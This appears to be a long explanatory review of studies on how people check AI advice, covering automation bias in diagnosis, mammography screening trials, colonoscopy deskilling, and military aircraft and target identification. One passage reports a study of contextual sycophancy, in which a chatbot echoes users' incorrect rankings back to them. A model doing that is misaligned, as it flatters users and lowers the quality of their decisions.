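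Physicians have also been reluctant to take correct advice in other trials. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it after AI assistance in only 35% to 47% of cases, depending on the physician. This reluctance is the opposite of the problem Qazi and colleagues studied, and a campaign against automation bias could make it worse.

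Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the largest recent gap with *RareLens*, their system that combines several models to recognise and manage rare diseases. They tested it with 23 physicians on 1,287 past cases, 371 of them rare diseases. A rare case counted as a success only if the physician or system was right at every stage, from first suspicion to prognosis. RareLens alone succeeded in 21.3% of rare cases, physicians with RareLens in 10.0%, and physicians alone in 0.8%. The physicians had committed to their own assessment before they saw the system's, which may have made them slower to change it.

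That measure leaves out the patients who did not have a rare disease. At the first screening, RareLens caught 78% of rare cases, compared with 57% for assisted physicians and 37% for unaided ones, yet overall accuracy was similar in all three conditions. The reported figures imply that RareLens raised a false alarm for at least 15% of the other patients and unaided physicians for at most 8%, a rate that assistance hardly changed. So the assisted physicians rejected many of the system's correct warnings but also spared a good number of people needless tests. Whether this was better than following the system depends on what the tests cost and on what happens to a patient whose disease goes unnoticed.

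Newer models will probably make a physician's check harder to justify on tests like these, because the check needs a higher catch rate as the model improves. Everett and colleagues used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In October 2026, Microsoft announced a diagnostic system that was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*).

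But all of these comparisons start from a case that somebody has already written up. A physician in a clinic decides what to ask and examine, and may notice that the record is wrong or that the patient looks much sicker than the notes describe. A model working from the notes can't correct for a symptom that nobody wrote down. Re-diagnosing every written case wastes the physician's advantage, because the physician is then working from the material where the model is strongest. A check would be more likely to work if the physician looked for facts that the model never received.

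A model that scores well on written cases may also do little for patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 facilities in Kenya to work with or without a language model, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. The model appeared safe, but any benefit was probably modest. Failures were rare in both groups, which left little room for improvement. The trial also had no group in which the model worked alone, so it can't show whether the clinical officers limited the model's benefit or protected patients from its errors. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that liability, regulation and payment rules limit how far anyone can test AI alone in live clinical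 settings.

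## Cancer screening with AI and human readers

Cancer screening is one of the few areas of medicine in which researchers have compared ways of combining AI and physicians on real patients. Screening programmes examine tens of thousands of people in the same way, and a cancer that everyone missed often shows up within a few years, so researchers can count the errors.

### Double reading of mammograms

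A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. In double reading, two radiologists each judge whether it looks suspicious enough to call the woman back for more tests. Many programmes, including Germany's, require the two to work independently, and a consensus conference or an arbiter may then settle the result, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. A second reader finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms, and discussion at the conference can remove some of those false alarms.

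European guidelines recommend double reading, but several countries have too few breast radiologists to sustain it, as *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes. Most of the mammograms they read also show no cancer. In the Swedish trial described below, about one woman in 150 who had ordinary double reading was diagnosed with breast cancer at the screening or in the next two years. Two readers still miss some cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives an estimate that 20–30% of the cancers diagnosed between screenings could have been spotted by radiologists on the previous mammogram.

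An AI system can read images separately from radiologists, advise radiologists while they read, or decide how many radiologists look at each image. When it advises, its effect depends heavily on whether the radiologist sees its answer before forming a judgement.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps determine a patient's next steps in care. Each image came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the share of images that radiologists rated correctly, with group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

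| Experience | Radiologists | AI rating right | AI rating wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the ratings were correct, the groups did about equally well, so those cases alone would have shown no benefit from experience. When the ratings were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the beginners, but they still got over half of the images wrong.

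The experiment probably overstates the danger in a clinic. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI system was simulated, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate. An incorrect BI-RADS category doesn't always change what happens to the patient. Because every image came with a rating, we can't tell from the results how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made alone.

A smaller experiment, published in July 2026, did include unaided readings. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers judge 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial system that marks suspicious areas. The system missed 14 of the cancers. The median reader found 71% of these (ten) unaided and 39% (five or six) with the AI. The extra misses are omission errors, and the comparison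 shows that most readers could have avoided them.

Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations on the unmarked cancer cases when readers had the AI (0.44 per second, down from 0.47). That drop seems too small to explain why detections fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked at a tumour and dismissed it because it had no mark, which would fit Parasuraman and Manzey's view that people can look at contrary evidence without taking it in.

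False marks did no such harm. Among healthy women whose images the AI had marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. One possible reason is that each mark came with a suspicion score, and low scores may have reassured readers. In one healthy woman's case, the scores were 10% and 35%, and the number of readers who marked something for recall fell from six to two with the AI. Chen's team recommends that developers focus on reducing missed cancers without adding many more marks, because cases with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none.

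False marks can mislead beginners, though. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated brain scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times both with and without the false marks. The study had only nine readers, too few to show that false marks can't mislead experts, and Dratsch and colleagues' results suggest that they can.

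### How far an AI estimate pulls a pathologist

Errors were unusually common in both mammography experiments. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, instead used errors that a working AI system produced. They asked 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then again two weeks later with the AI's estimates. In each round, participants had only ten seconds each for half the images.

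Laboratories need to know the percentage of tumour cells in a sample because a genetic test can miss a mutation if there are too few. For one common method the minimum is 25%, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. Of 560 estimates made with AI, 38 (7%) were wrong in the same direction as the AI, although the estimates made without it two weeks earlier had been right. Another 29 went from wrong to right with the AI's help. By this measure, following the AI lost nine more right answers than it gained.

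Yet the average error of the estimates fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. A hospital that measured only the average error would see an improvement and might not notice that some samples had moved to the wrong side of the threshold.

The researchers explain the pull of the AI's estimate as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a figure one has just seen. They modelled each final estimate as a weighted average:

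final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI's estimate

Here *w* is the weight a person gives to the AI, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who copies it. In Rosbach and colleagues' statistical model, the AI's weight was 0.44 and that of the person's earlier estimate was 0.55. Suppose a sample contains 15% tumour cells, a pathologist working alone would estimate 20%, and the AI's estimate is 60%. With *w* at 0.44, the final estimate is about 38%. The laboratory then runs a test on a sample with too few tumour cells for it, and may wrongly tell the patient's doctor that the tumour lacks a mutation.

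Giving the AI's estimate a weight near one half can be sensible, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually is. That is more than the roughly 30% weight people tend to give advice from others. The problem is that participants still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though less than when it was good.

The 7% figure understates how often participants made this error when it was possible, because the denominator includes all the images on which the AI was right. If the AI was on the wrong side of 25% for, say, five of the 20 images, the rate on those images would be at least 27%. The figure may also overstate the AI's influence, because people estimate tumour cells inconsistently by eye, and some participants would have changed their answers after two weeks even without AI. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how many.

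Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common. There were 19 with the ten-second limit and 19 without it. Similarly, Shaw and Nave's time limit didn't make people follow a wrong chatbot more often. The average error in the reversed cases was larger under time pressure (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but with so few cases this could be chance. The full set of estimates is better evidence, and there the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure. People in a hurry seem to have moved further towards the AI without crossing the 25% line more often.

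### Judging first

An obvious remedy is to make people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 online participants chose ingredient substitutions to cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to ask for it and some had to wait for it. These participants relied on wrong advice less than those who saw the advice and an explanation straight away, but they still sometimes followed it.

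Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, and in Shaw and Nave's experiments the people who don't were more likely to follow a wrong chatbot. If people must finish the task before seeing the AI's answer, the AI saves them no time or work, which is a problem for a screening programme that wants AI because it is short of radiologists.

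Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice can also make people reject good advice, which may be why the physicians who tested RareLens dismissed many of its correct warnings. In Everett and colleagues' study, clinicians did no better when they answered first than when they saw the AI's analysis first. Whether judging first is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and which kind of mistake does more harm.

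With double reading, another solution is to hide the AI's result from the radiologists until they have finished. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each examination without knowing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the case went to the consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI could not influence the first two readings, but the people at the conference could still defer to it or dismiss it.

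According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% interval 1.00 to 1.09). The AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). Replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI halved the number of human readings with no measurable drop in cancers found. Because the AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists, it is less clear what the remaining radiologist adds to detection, though a radiologist may still prevent needless recalls.

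### The MASAI trial: more readers where the risk is higher

The largest test of a different division of labour is the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

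In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years.

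| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Not counting extra readings to settle disagreements, only about 12% of the examinations therefore had two readers.

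The trial didn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, although news reports and the university itself presented the result as a 12% reduction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers set out to show that AI support was not worse by 20% or more, and narrowly succeeded. That is still a good result for a method that removed almost half of the reading.

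The increase in cancers found at screening is much clearer, but its value to patients is less certain. AI support found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have appeared within two years, interval cancers should have fallen far more. Chance may explain some of the difference. The rest must be cancers that would have appeared later, for which early treatment may help, or cancers that would never have caused trouble, for which treatment does only harm. Lund University describes the extra cancers as mostly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from these women's later screenings should help to show how many of the extra cancers would have caused trouble.

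Concentrating second readers on high-risk images can catch most missed cancers with much less work, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, and that the AI puts 1,000 women, including 45 of those with cancer, in the top risk group. One radiologist reads every image and misses a quarter of the cancers. That leaves about 11 missed cancers in the top group, so a perfect second reader would find one in about every 90 images. Among the other 9,000 women, the first reader misses about four, so the second reader would find one in about every 2,400 images. Rereading only the top group would therefore catch about three-quarters of the missed cancers with a tenth of the work. The second reader would also find cancers often enough to have a reason to keep looking.

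A cancer that the AI scores as low risk is the most likely to be missed, because only one radiologist sees it, probably without a mark to draw attention to it. In the Nottingham experiment, readers missed many more cancers of this kind when they had the AI. If such misses were common in practice, interval cancers in MASAI should have risen. They didn't, probably because the AI marked at least as many cancers that radiologists would have overlooked as it led them to miss. The trial tested the sorting and the marks together, so it can't show whether radiologists would have caught more of the AI's misses by reading the mammograms before they saw its marks.

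Some evidence on the AI's marks alone comes from AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in the number of women called back. So AI advice can help a single reader overall even if it makes that reader worse at finding the cancers the AI misses.

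Gommers told ecancer that the MASAI study does not support replacing radiologists, since at least one still read every examination. It isn't evidence against replacing them either, because no group relied on AI alone. The study also used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. An organisation in another field could use risk scores to allocate human checking only if it had tested those scores against real outcomes. If a system's worst errors come with low risk scores, sorting by score moves checkers away from the cases that need them most.

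### Detection without AI after AI becomes routine

All these arrangements rely on the human readers staying as good as they were. A 2025 study of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel, raised doubts about this. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the video, and they then used it on some dates and not on others. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

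They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The Hospitalist reports that doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience, according to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

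This was an observational study, so something other than AI could have caused the drop. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and that busier or more tired doctors may have found less. The detection rate in AI-assisted colonoscopies was 25.3%, also lower than the rate before AI arrived. This offers some support for his explanation, since a heavier schedule would be expected to affect every examination, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

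Zhou's main worry is that the earlier and later patients differed. But the later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and that difference should have raised detection. After adjustment for the measured differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Unmeasured differences could remain, and the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

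A change of habit is also more plausible than doctors with decades of practice forgetting how to recognise an adenoma in three months. An earlier eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, which both Zhou and the Polish team cite, found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the image when the software was on. Doctors who get used to waiting for the software to mark something may keep searching less actively when it is off.

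A habit like that might fade once the AI is gone, and a Norwegian trial is consistent with this. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

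| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The experienced doctors' results are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss as large as the Polish one. But these doctors had gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors did gain, but the first and last phases were an average of 17 months apart, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

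The trial differs from the Polish comparison because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other patients, as Pedersen and colleagues point out. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, though learning could have masked a decline there too. Budzyń's team, replying to letters about their study, called it "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is therefore weak, but a temporary loss remains a real possibility during routine use, when doctors have to catch what the AI misses.

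Such a loss could easily go unnoticed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 patients have adenomas and the AI marks them in 80. The doctor accepts all the marks and finds 70% of the other 20 unaided, so 94 patients have their adenomas detected. If the doctor's unaided detection falls to 50%, the total falls to 90. The hospital's detection rate has dropped by only 4 percentage points, while the doctor's detection rate for adenomas the AI missed has dropped by 20. If the doctor's rate fell to zero, the hospital would still detect 80% of cases, but the doctor's check would add nothing. Telling this doctor to be more careful would not help much, because someone who can no longer spot an unmarked adenoma can't tell that the AI missed it.

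van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter replying to the Polish study, argue that doctors may reasonably shift their attention to other tasks when a tool takes one over, provided that they can still manage when it fails or misleads them. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. If the AI helps, patients examined during that practice lose its benefit, so some of the practice could take place in simulation, which the letter also suggests.

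## West Point cadets identifying aircraft with algorithmic advice

Armed forces now use AI systems to help identify targets. The people checking these systems may be junior officers, who have much less practice at the task than doctors with years of experience reading medical images. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. The comparison group came from a 2022 survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the comparison group did, and the researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI may be the reason.

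### One round of the task

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had a guide to three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They first practised on five clear images with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten timed rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each.

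Suppose a cadet looks at a partly obscured aircraft and answers "friendly". A message then says that an AI algorithm has identified it as an enemy aircraft and has undergone extensive testing and training for these conditions. The cadet sees the first answer again and keeps or changes it. In other rounds, the adviser is a human analyst. In about half of the rounds with advice, the message describes the adviser as still in testing and training. Sometimes no advice arrives and the first answer stands.

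The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so advice from a "well-tested" source was wrong about as often as advice from any other source. Participants didn't know this.

In the five harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden, so participants couldn't always tell whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues therefore counted errors only in the five easier rounds. They could measure commission errors but not omission errors, because nobody could revise an answer in a round without advice.

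### How often people changed their answers

The paper's text gives these rates for changing an answer after advice:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Adviser well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

The paper's summary tables give much higher overall rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, and the paper does not explain the difference. The tables leave out the rounds without advice, but including them would lower the rates only to about 12% and 20%. The figures in the text are roughly half those in the tables, so they may count only some of the changes. The tables' figures are probably the better measure, since Horowitz and Kahn also found a rate of 23% in the full public sample. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers roughly 60% as often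 as the public.

The cadets responded to what they were told about testing, while the matched public barely did. Neither group treated advice from the AI significantly differently from advice from the human analyst. The cadets' caution seems to have applied to advice in general. Similarly, the physicians misled by ChatGPT might have believed a mistaken colleague too.

### Wrong advice followed and right advice refused

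A changed answer may be better or worse than the first, so Kahn and colleagues also counted how often people followed wrong advice from the AI or did not follow correct advice.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow right advice ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

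The 3.9% and 9.0% understate how likely each group was to follow wrong advice. The AI gave advice in four of the nine conditions, so 702 people with five easier rounds each would have had about 1,560 rounds with AI advice. The table's 1,592 is close to that, so it must include the rounds in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The study's regression uses only rounds with wrong advice. After adjustment for other differences, it estimates the chance of following that advice at 8.3% for cadets (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

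Even these figures include rounds in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and the AI agreed with it. During practice, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If their first answers were equally accurate, wrong advice led cadets to abandon a right answer about 11% of the time and the public about 35% of the time. The time limits probably made first answers less accurate than that, but the cadets' advantage may well be larger than the paper reports.

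The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem, which is that they count a cadet as rejecting the AI's advice even when the cadet's first answer was right and the AI agreed with it. If half of the advice was right, the cadets "rejected" about 89% of the right advice. But at their practice accuracy, their first answer would have been right in about 77 of every 100 rounds with right advice, leaving only 23 with an error to correct. At least 66 of the 89 "rejections" must then have been agreement.

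These counts do not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups were more prone to aversion than to automation bias, or their conclusion that cadets were no less averse than the public. The cadets probably had more correct first answers for the AI to confirm, so a similar total is likely to include fewer cases where they actually rejected its advice. That would fit the researchers' original prediction that cadets would be less averse.

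### Training or skill

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as good news about training. The paper itself cautions that it cannot prove training caused the difference. Cadets in every major learn about AI and military technology, and their lower error rate remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex.

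However, the same regression provides evidence against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. The estimated effect of AI background on how often they followed wrong advice was close to zero, and slightly in the direction of following it more often.

Skill at the task is a strong rival explanation. With only two possible answers, the public's 52% accuracy during practice is about what guessing would produce, even though the images were clear and there was no time limit. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice from a source described as well tested. Many of these people apparently weren't using the evidence even during practice, so when they followed wrong advice, the cause may not have been automation bias.

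Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey of ordinary adults supports this explanation. People who got every practice image wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. The perfect scorers also changed their answers more often for a well-tested AI (20%) than for one still in testing (16%), while poor scorers made little distinction between the two. The cadets differed from the public in the same two ways.

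The practice scores measure skill badly because they come from only five questions. If everyone had guessed, the scores would have had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 22 percentage points. The standard deviation for the matched public was 25 points. Comparing the squares of these figures suggests that about four-fifths of the variation was luck. Adjusting for practice scores, which was supposed to remove the effect of skill, therefore mostly removed luck. The remaining gap between cadets and public could still reflect skill, or how hard people tried.

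The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were the 45% of those invited who volunteered, and they earned a little course credit for finishing. They were more likely to be men and to be studying science or engineering. They also took the test three years after the public did, and ChatGPT was released in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task had not changed and that most people's knowledge of AI probably hadn't changed much either. AI background was also only weakly related to errors, which suggests that the delay mattered less than it might seem.

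West Point may have taught its cadets to study images carefully. If so, an armed force that wanted the same result would need to train people in the task itself, and a course about AI might achieve little. To test this, researchers could randomly choose which cadets receive the AI instruction first, or give members of the public enough practice to match the cadets' accuracy before any advice appeared. Michael Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", so the result may not extend to serving troops even if training explains it.

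### A little knowledge of AI

Kahn and colleagues also draw on Horowitz and Kahn's main finding, that people with a little knowledge of AI rely on it most, to argue for education. In their 2023 paper, Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index of AI background. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

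The rates count changes to both right and wrong answers, so the peak shows the most reliance but not necessarily the most over-reliance. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, so the 16% describes very few people. The paper has better evidence of calibration from people who did poorly during practice. Among them, the share of changes that corrected an error instead of introducing one rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

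It is also unclear where the cadets would fall on this curve. In the statistical model, a person with background *x* has log-odds of changing an answer (a measure that rises and falls with the probability) that differ from those of a person with no background by:

1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

This is largest when *x* is 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. On a slightly different version of the index, the cadets averaged 0.41 and the matched public 0.25, so the model would put the cadets almost exactly at the peak. The simple averages peak earlier, at around 0.2, and decline beyond about 0.3, which would put the cadets past the peak. Kahn and colleagues' view that the cadets had moved beyond the stage of over-reliance fits the averages but not the model.

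### Training tested against a comparison group

The physicians in Pakistan followed wrong advice despite 20 hours of training, but that trial had no untrained group. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) included one. Some classes at a French middle school took a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, where pupils practised judging prompts and answers. Two days later, 116 pupils, 76 of whom had attended the workshop, solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

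Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. They accepted good prompts nearly as often as the others did (74.4% versus 79.2%), so the workshop doesn't seem to have made them suspicious of all prompts. However, the difference between its effects on good and poor prompts was not statistically significant. After accepting a poor prompt, pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up question about twice as often as the others (59.2% versus 27.9%).

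The timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, and 27 pupils who attended missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The test also came too soon to show whether the habits last. Still, the workshop gave pupils practice in the checking they would later need, which many AI courses do not.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) reports a more limited benefit from training in prompting and AI literacy. The training improved a chatbot's advice by making it less likely to copy users' incorrect rankings back to them. But users' errors still carried over into the chatbot's responses, which lowered the users' final performance. The paper concludes that such training may not be enough without changes to the system itself.

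### Experiments in other armed forces

Soldiers elsewhere have also relied on AI less than many critics feared. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments with a replica of a real AI targeting system. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might be harmed. The gap disappeared when the information was more detailed. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

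That comparison shows which source people preferred, but not how many wrong recommendations they would have caught. People who trust an AI less than an officer may still trust both too much. The comparison also does not show whether the extra detail helped people judge when to rely on a recommendation or only made them rely on recommendations more.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment that did include known errors. In it, 81 trainee officers each watched 12 short videos and decided whether to shoot a person who approached friendly troops. Some videos carried labels like those of an object-recognition system, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels detectably changed the trainees' decisions.

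The researchers think that participants trusted what they saw. With only 81 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the explanation is plausible because participants could see whether the person held a weapon or a phone. It also fits the skill explanation for the West Point result. Someone approving a wartime strike may have no such direct view, which would put them closer to the position of a cadet in the harder rounds. In those rounds, people in Horowitz and Kahn's public sample changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often when the advice came from an AI.

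### Telling users how well a system was tested

The cadets' response to the testing descriptions suggests telling people how thoroughly a system has been tested. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey experiment at two US war colleges, in which senior officers expressed more trust in AI that was more precise and under some human control and international oversight. These were stated attitudes, so they don't show what the officers would do with an actual recommendation.

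Users also have to understand the information. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a score of 85% on a standard benchmark may mean little to an ordinary user, and recommends plain summaries of how a system is likely to perform. A cadet who is told only that a system has undergone "extensive testing" doesn't learn which identifications to doubt. A more useful summary might give the error rate when an aircraft's tail is hidden.

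A description of testing can also mislead people who pay attention to it. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the adviser described as "well-tested", although it was no more accurate than the other. This was reasonable given what they had been told. But if a supplier exaggerated its testing, or had tested the system under easier conditions than those of actual use, the claim would be more likely to mislead these cadets than people who ignored it.

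## Patriot and Aegis, two air defence systems run in different ways

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating Patriot, a ground-based air defence system, had to identify aircraft as the West Point cadets did in their survey, but with live missiles. They shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The US Navy has a similar system, Aegis, on its ships, but leaves more of the decisions to its sailors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the two services to show how an organisation's rules and training can encourage automation bias.

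Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptor missiles towards them. Both also offer roughly the same degrees of automation.

| Mode | Who identifies the target | Who decides to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | A person | A person |
| Automatic identification | The system | A person |
| Semi-automatic engagement | The system, which also picks out threats | A person |
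| Automatic engagement | The system | The system, unless a person stops it |

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. But according to Kahn and colleagues, in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the mistaken launch.

### The shootdowns of 2003

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when a Patriot battery detected it. Patriot's control station shows the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. It showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The system sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. It got no reply, and the crew fired.

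The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, gives the time as less than ten seconds. The two accounts may measure from different points. Even a minute was short for this crew, whose communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and had no wider picture of the aircraft around them.

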